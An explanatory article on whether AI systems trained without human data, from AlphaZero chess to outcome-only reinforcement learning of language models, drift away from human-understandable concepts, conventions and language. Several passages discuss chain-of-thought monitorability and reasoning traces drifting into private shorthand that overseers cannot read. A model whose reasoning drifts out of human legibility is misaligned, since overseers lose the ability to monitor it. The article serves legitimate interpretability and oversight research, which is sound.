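# Do AI systems trained without human data drift away from concepts people can understand?

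## What "without human data" means and what can drift

Most AI systems learn at least partly from records of what people have written, played or done. A chess program can learn by copying grandmasters' moves. A language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, starts by learning to predict text that people wrote. Other systems learn with little or no human data. Their developers set a goal that a computer can check, such as winning the game or reaching the correct answer, and let the system find its own method. The worry is that the system may find a method no person can follow, which would make its errors and misconduct harder to catch.

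Training towards a checkable goal usually uses reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. The system's policy is the probability that it picks each action in each situation. In self-play, the system's opponents or partners are copies of itself, so it can generate unlimited practice games without people supplying them.

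### Four training regimes

The strictest meaning of "without human data" is training from rules alone. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, started with random moves and was given no knowledge of the games except their rules, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

The phrase means something much weaker for language models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These models first learn from a huge body of human text, and only their later training leaves out worked solutions. In that later training, they practise on problems with checkable answers, and the reward depends only on the final answer. The text a model writes before its answer, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, is not rewarded directly. This is outcome-only reinforcement learning, which many papers call RLVR (reinforcement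 learning with verifiable rewards). Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the initial training on human text leaves models with a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do.

A third regime keeps people involved as judges. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people judge samples of a language model's output, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce output that the reward model scores highly. People write none of the answers, but their preferences still influence every answer through the reward model.

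Imitation uses the most human data. People provide demonstrations (games, dialogues, worked solutions), and training makes the system more likely to produce the same moves or words. The human examples cover every step, including steps that do not affect the result. Developers often combine training regimes, for instance by starting with imitation and then training with a reward model.

### Concepts, conventions and language

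Something is legible here if a human reader, or a stand-in for one, can understand it correctly. Three things can become less legible, and each needs its own test.

The concepts inside a network are the hardest to see. A network computes many thousands of unlabeled numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. To look for a human concept in them, researchers label many chess positions for that concept, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), and record the activations for each position. They then train a simple model, called a concept probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe predicts well, and better than the same kind of probe trained on the raw board, the network has computed something related to the concept. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, caution that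 probing measures only correlation, so the information may be present without affecting the move. A simple probe can also miss a concept that the network encodes in a complicated way, so a poor score doesn't prove that the concept is absent. Researchers can probe only for concepts that someone has defined.

Conventions of behaviour are regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. They are often arbitrary, as with driving on the left or the right. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game of ten levers to show why this makes it hard to coordinate with a stranger. Two players each pull a lever without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Two agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Paired with a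 stranger who also picks among those nine, an agent can expect about 0.11. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play that maximises the team's own score will never choose it.

The natural test of a convention is therefore whether it works with human partners. Such trials are slow and expensive, so Hu and colleagues also used cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. If two agents trained by the same method cannot cooperate, people are unlikely to do better with either of them. But a lower score in cross-play shows only that some convention existed. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, measured conventions more directly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other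 limited hints. For each card played, they computed the chance of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Players who share conventions fail less often than that. The difference was 26.2 percentage points in a set of human games and 21.7 for the most convention-dependent agents in the study. The human games came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so the figure does not describe casual players, but it does show that people can also rely heavily on conventions. Newcomers to the human games can look up those conventions, which people playing with a self-play agent usually cannot do.

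Language drift is a change in the wording or meaning of a system's language away from human usage during reinforcement learning. Here the test is whether readers can understand the text, but researchers disagree about who the reader should be. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) take the reader to be the person who asked the question. They have a language model grade each reasoning trace from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). A confused argument can still get a 4 if the reader can follow the confusion. They separately grade whether the trace contains all the necessary steps, but neither grade shows that the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead test whether a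 weaker model can finish the problem when given the opening part of a trace.

The choice of measure matters. Emmons and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a legibility score of 99.7%, yet it ranked eleventh of twelve models for how much its traces helped a weaker model. Both results can be right, because every sentence of a trace may be clear while the trace skips steps that a weaker reader needs. Both measures also differ from monitorability, which is how reliably an overseer can tell what a system is doing from its traces, actions or activations.

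### The KL penalty

The commonest way to hold a system near human behaviour during reinforcement learning is to charge it for moving away. This requires a measure of distance between two policies, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_human) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_human(y) )

Here π is the policy in training, π_human is a reference policy that learned from human data, and the sum runs over every possible output y. Each term compares how likely the two policies are to produce y, and weights the comparison by how often π produces it. The total is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. It grows large when the system often does things that the human policy rarely does. Training with a KL penalty then means choosing π to

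maximise E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_human)

where E[r] is the average reward and β sets the price of departure. In language models the algorithm usually charges this price token by token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_human(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Call the solution π\*. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging turns the objective, for any policy π, into β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. Researchers in control theory had found the same exponential form years before it reached language models.

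A smaller β lets the best policy move further from the human policy. Suppose the human policy picks option A with probability 0.9 and option B with probability 0.1, and B earns a reward of 1 while A earns 0. At β = 1, the formula gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the best policy picks B with probability 0.27/1.17 ≈ 0.23. At β = 0.2, the weight of B rises to 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8, and the probability of picking B rises to about 0.94.

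| Policy | Probability of B | KL from human policy | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human policy unchanged | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best policy for β = 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | **0.16** | 0.22 |
| Best policy for β = 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.96 | −1.02 | **0.55** |
| Always B | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 0.54 |

The second row shows the penalty's drawback. At β = 1, the system still picks A more than three times in four, even though A earns nothing, because the penalty discourages every departure from human behaviour, including improvements.

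The penalty helps when several outputs earn the same reward. Suppose B can be written in plain English or in a private shorthand, and the human policy prefers the English nine to one. Because both versions earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio stays nine to one for any β above zero. Without the penalty, a policy that always writes shorthand scores as well as one that always writes English, so the objective doesn't favor either. Pure outcome-only training has no such penalty, and AlphaZero doesn't even have a π_human to measure distance from.

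### Two rival expectations

Researchers disagree about what to expect when nothing holds a system near human behaviour. Some expect the task itself to keep it close. The structure of chess, for example, means that any player good enough to win must in some form take account of material and the king's safety. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that every additional task or piece of data rules out some ways of representing the world, so the more a system can do, the fewer representations remain open to it. They found that more capable vision models resembled one another more closely, and that better language models more closely resembled vision models.

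Yamins and Nayebi (2026) have since proved a version of the idea in *Contravariance Theory*. Suppose two networks solve the same hard task with no spare units. If their layers just before the output are the same up to a linear transformation, so are all the earlier layers, and even the individual units correspond. These conditions are strict, though, and large networks in practice have many spare units.

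The measurements are also in dispute. In the study by Huh and colleagues, the similarity between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the scores for the similarity that large models show by chance. After this correction, according to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), overall similarity largely stopped growing with model size, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend, and they regard overall convergence as an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models represented their inputs similarly but reasoned about them differently.

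Even if networks do converge, their similarity to each other does not establish similarity to people. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, since a specialist may do better with shortcuts that correspond to nothing outside its task. AlphaZero is a specialist, so looking for human concepts in its network is a harder test of the idea than looking for them in a language model. The argument does not extend to conventions either, such as which lever to choose in the lever game, whose structure leaves nine equally good answers.

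The opposite expectation is that nothing keeps a system legible if training doesn't reward legibility. Korbak and colleagues observe that earlier language models were trained almost entirely on data that people had produced or judged. Reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes doesn't depend on such data and "might no longer incentivise legibility", especially as developers use more computing power for it.

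Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved formal versions of this suspicion. They define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, averaged over prompts. (The order is the reverse of the one in the penalty, so the measure becomes large when the model stops producing things that people would write.) Drift has a fixed upper limit under imitation, because the model is pulled towards one set of examples. It has no limit under outcome-only training, because the trace can change in any way that leaves the answer correct. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This last result is weaker than it sounds, because their measure covers the answer as well as the trace. A model that only becomes more certain of the right answer than people are therefore counts as drifting, even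 if its reasoning stays in perfect English.

Drift may not happen even when nothing limits it, because reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from, a principle known as RL's Razor. Sullivan and Koller argue that this holds only when the starting model can already do the task. They trained two versions of each of three small language models on school mathematics, one by imitation and one by outcome-only reinforcement learning. They then showed other models part of each trace, without the question, and had them guess the answer. For Llama and Gemma, which could solve almost none of the problems before training, the other models guessed less accurately from the traces of the reinforcement-learning versions than from those of the imitation versions. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. The evidence is thin,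 since it comes from one dataset and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, but it suggests looking for drift in tasks that a model could not have learned to do from human text alone.

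## AlphaZero chess: which human concepts the network learned

AlphaZero learned chess without human text or games, so any human concept in its network must come from the game itself or from the program's design. McGrath and colleagues, a team at DeepMind and Google that included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched the network for such concepts. AlphaZero offered a cleaner test than the networks in which earlier researchers had found human concepts, because those networks had learned from human data, and some had learned to sort images into categories that people chose.

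### The network and its training

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search explores continuations, using the probabilities to choose which moves to follow and the estimates to judge the resulting positions. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, which they compare to the intuitive side of a player's thinking.

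The network receives the current board and the seven positions before it, and processes them in 20 successive blocks. Each block adds its result to its input and passes on 16,384 activations, 256 for each square. A block combines information only from nearby squares, so it takes several blocks to connect a bishop with a square at the far end of a long diagonal.

Training started from random weights. AlphaZero played against itself and ran 800 simulated continuations before each move. The training algorithm then adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured and the result of the game. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, learning to predict those moves makes the network stronger, which improves the next round of search. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps and saved a copy after every thousand. The procedure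 does not reward moves or activations for being human-like.

### How the probes worked

In this study, a concept was any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. Many of the rules came from Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program that scores positions with handwritten formulas. Its total score is the sum of separate terms for material, king safety, mobility, threats and other factors. The researchers wrote another 116 rules. Some give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces at once, and others give a count, such as the number of isolated pawns.

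They took their positions from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human games. For each concept they trained a probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others that the probe had not seen. The probe multiplies each activation in a block by a weight and adds up the results:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. For concepts with a numerical score c, training chooses the weights that minimise

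average of (g(z) − c)² + λ · Σ|w|

The first term measures the probe's error. The second adds a penalty for every weight, which pushes most of the weights to zero. A probe that can only compute a weighted sum of a few activations has little capacity to compute a complicated concept by itself. If it succeeds, the network has probably already computed most of the concept.

The score for a numerical concept is r²:

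r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. At 0.75, the squared errors add up to a quarter of what guessing the average would give. For yes-or-no concepts the researchers rescaled accuracy in the same spirit, so that guessing at random scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

The researchers used two controls to avoid misreading a high score. The raw-board probe identifies concepts that need no computation, such as a player's number of pieces. The researchers also trained probes to predict random numbers assigned to the positions. These probes scored zero everywhere, so the method does not find patterns in arbitrary labels.

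The results appear in what-when-where plots, one for each concept (the "what"). One axis gives the training step (when), another gives the block (where), and the height of the surface gives the probe's score. The edge at block zero is the raw-board control. The edge at step zero gives the scores for a network with random weights, because even an untrained network spreads the board over many more numbers, which can make a concept easier to predict. If the surface is flat along both edges and high elsewhere, the network learned during training to compute something related to the concept.

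### What the probes found

For Stockfish's total score, r² was very low early in training and began to climb after about 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, it exceeded 0.75 after 10 blocks. Scores for many other concepts started to rise near 32,000 steps. In the trained network, scores typically increased over the early blocks and levelled off by about the tenth. A second training run from different random weights produced very similar plots.

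Some of the concepts involve more than the pieces' current placement. One is whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Probes predicted this with high accuracy, and the accuracy rose through the network's layers. McGrath and colleagues took this as a sign that the network computes at least one move ahead even without the search.

The researchers also fitted a simple formula to the network's estimate of who is winning, using only the difference in the number of each type of piece. The weights settled near the conventional piece values after 128,000 training steps. When the formula instead used six of Stockfish's broader terms, material became important first. King safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps, when probes also began to find many concepts inside the network.

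Kramnik reached a similar order by watching games between successive versions of AlphaZero, before seeing the other results. The version at 16,000 steps misevaluated material in complex positions, and the version at 32,000 steps exploited this. The next version handled king safety better, and the one after that predicted more accurately which attacks would succeed. This is one player's opinion, and Kramnik was an author of the study, but it links the probe results to differences a strong human player could see in the games.

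### Concepts that faded or never appeared

The same plots contain evidence of divergence. In well-trained networks, the scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. Imbalance compares the two sides' mix of pieces and gives a bonus for, for example, having both bishops. By the last block, a linear probe could no longer recover it at all.

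The network's match with human concepts varied with training time as well as depth. In their 2022 journal version, McGrath and colleagues note that the match with Stockfish's threats term first improved during training, then weakened as AlphaZero grew stronger. Material also became harder to predict from the later blocks after about 100,000 steps. One would expect this if a network first learned something close to a human concept and then moved away from it.

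A less dramatic explanation is that the network may use the information in an early block and then drop it, or encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Stockfish's threats term also combines which threats exist with how much each is worth, and probes did well on specific threats such as the capture of a queen. AlphaZero may therefore detect the same threats as Stockfish but value them differently, in which case a human player could still recognise the individual threats.

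Probes did poorly on the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as the player's bishop, and a few other concepts scored near zero in every block. Most of these failures involved pawns. The researchers suspect their method is at fault, because there are more pawns than other pieces and a probe that must keep most of its weights at zero is poorly suited to counting them. The failures therefore do not show that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure.

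The probe's largest mistakes had a pattern too. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of errors from the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10. In 12 of these positions the probe's estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The mismatch probably has an explanation that any chess player can follow. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula can ignore the fact that a queen is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

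The network's later blocks are the least understood. Most scores stop rising around block 10, so the researchers acknowledge that their concepts mainly describe the first half of the network. They also tried a method that needs no list of concepts. It breaks each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns, which the researchers interpret by looking at where on the board each one is active. Some patterns were easy to interpret, such as one that counts how many enemy pieces can reach each square, but most of those in later blocks remain unexplained.

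### A different route through the openings

A network could end up with human concepts but learn the game differently from people. To compare AlphaZero's training with the history of human play, McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves in bits of entropy. An entropy of h bits means the moves are as varied as 2^h equally likely moves.

| Player | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
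| AlphaZero's network (start of training; after a million steps) | 4.32 bits, or 20 moves | 2.86 bits, or about 7 |
| Human players (1400–1800; top play, late 20th century) | 0.33 bits, or about 1.3 | 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 |

AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down, whereas people at first almost always advanced the king's pawn two squares and slowly broadened their choice. The comparison is rough, partly because the earliest human figure rests on 135 recorded games. The human record also shows the shared knowledge of fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's includes its early, weak play. In addition, AlphaZero's training games included deliberate randomness, which keeps its first moves somewhat varied.

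Separate training runs also sometimes produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that experts now consider about equally good. After a million steps, two of four networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly favoured the alternative. Each run seems to have settled on one arbitrarily, as in the lever game. In chess, this hardly makes the networks harder to understand, because both replies are sound and people have studied both.

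### Does the network use the concepts?

As with probing in general, a high score does not show that AlphaZero uses a concept, and the probes could find only concepts on the researchers' list. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a 2025 study of the same program, searched for concepts outside human knowledge. Another reason for doubt is that the positions came from human games, where human concepts may fit best. McGrath and colleagues used a fixed set of these positions so that any change in the scores would come from the network.

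Researchers can test whether a network uses the information that a probe detects by changing the network's activations. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, a 2026 study of networks that plan routes, describes the standard technique, activation patching. The researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. A large change shows that the output depends on the copied activations. Researchers working on the board game Hex in the same period studied both whether an AlphaZero-style network represented concepts and whether it used them.

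Most of the causal evidence for chess comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest open-source chess model, which follows AlphaZero's training method. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) proposes open-source models as stand-ins. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a version of Leela that had learned to predict the results of searches run by an earlier Leela network. This version is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each square.

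Jenner and colleagues asked whether the Leela network, without search, computes future moves before choosing the current one. People do this when they calculate a combination, but a network could also play well by recognising patterns in the current position. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

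To test whether the network relies on that third move, they changed a small detail of the board that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered run into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. Copying the activations on the third move's destination square (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

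They also found part of the mechanism. Transformers use components called attention heads to move information between squares. One head in layer 12 often moves information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. About 1.5 million numbers control such transfers, and setting only the one for this transfer to zero cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movement patterns of knights, bishops or rooks. The researchers took the heads that match the piece making the third move and blocked them from passing on information about the square it moves to. The log odds then fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

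A simple probe could identify the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Together, the probe results and the interventions are much stronger evidence than a probe score alone, because they show that the information is present and that removing it changes the move.

However, this result covers only difficult puzzles with one clearly best line, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. It establishes the use of one human method, calculating ahead, but does not confirm that AlphaZero or Leela uses king safety, mobility or any other particular concept that McGrath and colleagues probed.

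### Longer lines and overridden solutions

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the method to longer puzzles. The fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of position. A probe could recover some information about the seventh move, but with low accuracy. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two different first moves about equal probability. Disturbing the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of starting the other, as expected if the network compares both. The strength of these effects depended heavily on which squares the moves shared and on whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz therefore leaves open whether the network plans in a general sense or has learned an elaborate set of patterns.

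Similar evidence exists outside chess. According to *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Taufeeque and colleagues could use a network's activations to predict its actions in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, roughly 50 steps ahead. Changing those activations changed what the network did next.

A network can have a look-ahead mechanism that does not decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each of Leela's layers directly into the part that selects a move, to see which move the network would have chosen at that stage. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the full network chose another. Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working, but something in the last layers outweighed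 it.

Most of the lost solutions were sacrifices, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. To describe the shift, Sandmann and colleagues returned to Stockfish 8's human-written terms. For each layer they computed

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m and c is a term such as king safety. The result is the average change in c that the layer's preferred moves would bring. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the enemy king and creating threats. Later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

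The researchers then shifted the activations in layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously failed. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of adjustment raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had solved before. Random shifts of the same size helped much less.

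This is the closest that the causal work comes to the evaluative concepts in the AlphaZero study. Researchers used a human term, such as "the opponent's threats", to find a direction that changed the network's play in the expected way. This does not show that the network stores the concept as people define it, because the researchers derived the direction from its effect on the output. They also ran the intervention on only one network. The overridden puzzles are still a warning for oversight, because someone who predicted Leela's moves from the look-ahead mechanism would have been wrong in thousands of positions, even though every part of the explanation was in human terms.

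### Unfamiliar positions: Chess960

The remaining doubt is that a probe might succeed on ordinary games because certain familiar arrangements of pieces go along with a concept. Chess960 can be used to check this because it keeps the normal rules but shuffles the pieces on each player's back row, which makes memorised openings useless. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues had strong players label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six strategic concepts. They combined these with positions from a collection of 1,500 standard ones.

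Sandmann and colleagues' network was a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions rather than from self-play. Its results show how far concept probes carry over to unusual positions, but not what happens when a system learns chess entirely by itself.

The table gives the accuracy of the best of three types of probe. The researchers trained the probes in both columns on standard chess. Random guessing would score 50%.

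| Concept | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues summarise the drop in accuracy as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But most of the falls in their table are smaller, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three types of probe, with 14 of the 18 below ten. Accuracy on Chess960 also stays well above chance. Part of the drop may come from the probes, which were trained only on standard positions. Probes trained only on Chess960 were even less accurate for several concepts, but they had far fewer training examples.

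The change with depth was larger. The researchers probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Most concepts were fairly easy to detect in layers 2 and 5, where one common type of probe was about 70–85% accurate. By layer 15 accuracy was typically 50–65%, close to guessing for some concepts. The researchers describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations" because training rewards good play rather than human-like thinking.

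Fading is weak evidence for that conclusion. In Cruz's experiments, information about future moves also became much harder to read in Leela's last layer, even though patching had shown that the network used some of it earlier. Once a layer has turned information into a preference for a move, later layers may no longer need it in its original form. Concepts also faded with depth in the network that learned from Stockfish without self-play, so the fading in AlphaZero need not come from the absence of human games. To test whether it does, researchers would have to train the same network twice, once on human games and once by self-play, and apply the same probes to both. None of these studies made that comparison.

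## AlphaZero chess: concepts that grandmasters had to be taught

Concept probes cannot show whether AlphaZero has learned things about chess that people don't know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) therefore searched the network without a list of human concepts, then tried to teach four grandmasters what they found. They revised the study for a journal in 2025, under the title *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

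The researchers picture human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. McGrath and colleagues had studied the overlap. The remaining parts are what only people know and what only the machine knows. The best-known candidate for machine-only knowledge comes from a 2016 Go match, in which the program AlphaGo surprised its opponent, Lee Sedol, with a strong and unfamiliar 37th move. People can learn machine-only concepts, which then become part of the overlap.

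### Finding a concept without a human label

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing superfluous. As with the linear probes, they assume that a weighted sum of activations can measure how strongly a concept is present, but they use AlphaZero's own search instead of human labels to determine the weights.

For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, it should be more strongly present along that line than along the others. The researchers therefore looked for a list of weights v such that

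v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every step t

where z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻(t) is the list after t moves of a rejected one. Among all the solutions, they took the one with the smallest Σ|v|, so that most of the weights are zero, as in the probes. (A list containing only zeros would satisfy the inequality as printed, so a usable version must require some positive difference.) This is a convex optimisation problem, a kind in which a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall.

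Suppose a layer had only two activations. After one move, the preferred line is 2 higher than the rejected line on the first activation and 1 lower on the second. After two moves, it is 1 higher on the first and 3 higher on the second. A positive weight on the first activation alone satisfies both conditions, but a positive weight on the second alone fails the condition after one move.

A real layer can have thousands of activations, which means many different lists of weights would separate one pair of lines by chance. To reduce this risk, the researchers compared the preferred line with several rejected ones, some of which branched off from it only after a few moves. They ignored pairs that AlphaZero rated about equal, and they reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

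The positions came from AlphaZero's own games. The researchers kept those in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. Moves that only the stronger version prefers are likely to depend on something it learned late in training.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the resulting vectors described familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To remove them, the researchers first tested whether they could teach each concept to a weaker network. They collected prototypes of the concept, which were positions where the same weights favoured AlphaZero's preferred line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes,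 minimising the KL divergence between its move probabilities and the final version's, and tested it on the rest.

Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the student agree with AlphaZero less than 20% of the time, so a concept may have been removed because it had no suitable student, not because a student failed to learn it. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that is impossible to teach. Success with a student network is also weak evidence that people can learn a concept, since the student shares AlphaZero's architecture and part of its training.

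To filter for novelty, the researchers fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of basic directions from the activations for each group of games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions in one set, and again from k directions in the other. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

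### What the rank comparison measures

The claim that AlphaZero has any machine-only concepts rests partly on a simpler comparison, which the researchers also used to decide which layers to search. They calculated the rank of the activation lists for positions from each source. The rank of a set of lists is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce them all. For example, the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two.

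| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the board) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than those from human games, a difference of about 5%. The input boards have almost the same rank in both sets, so a higher input rank alone does not explain the extra directions.

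Schut and colleagues call rank an informal proxy for the number of concepts. It is a rough proxy because one concept can involve several directions and several concepts can share a direction. Rank also counts every direction equally, however little the games vary along it, so some of the extra directions may have little to do with good play. Each set of games may also have directions that the other lacks, so a higher rank for AlphaZero's games does not mean that they contain everything in the human games.

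A deeper limitation is that the rank comparison and the novelty filter both measure how AlphaZero's network responds to positions from human games, not what the players knew. An idea could therefore count as new even if grandmasters understand it but rarely play it, perhaps because opponents avoid it or because it is too risky without a computer's accuracy.

### Teaching four grandmasters

All four participants had won world championship titles of some kind. A blog post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-authored the earlier probing study, so he already knew AlphaZero's play well.

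Each player worked at home in three phases. They first spent about two hours choosing moves in puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They then spent about an hour studying the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and about two hours working on new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept, so the players had to work it out from the moves. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a total that apparently counts the first set twice.

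| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |

Altogether, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. These counts come from the journal version. In 2023, Schut and colleagues gave only percentages, and grandmaster 4's final score was 44%, which corresponds to 7 out of 16. The journal table lists 7 out of 15 but keeps the old gain of 6 points, so either the count or the gain is wrong. Either way, this player solved only one more puzzle than before.

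### A bishop move, a queen retreat and the concepts that failed

One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned involves quietly improving a piece's placement and then, much later, making a surprising sacrifice. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two afterwards.

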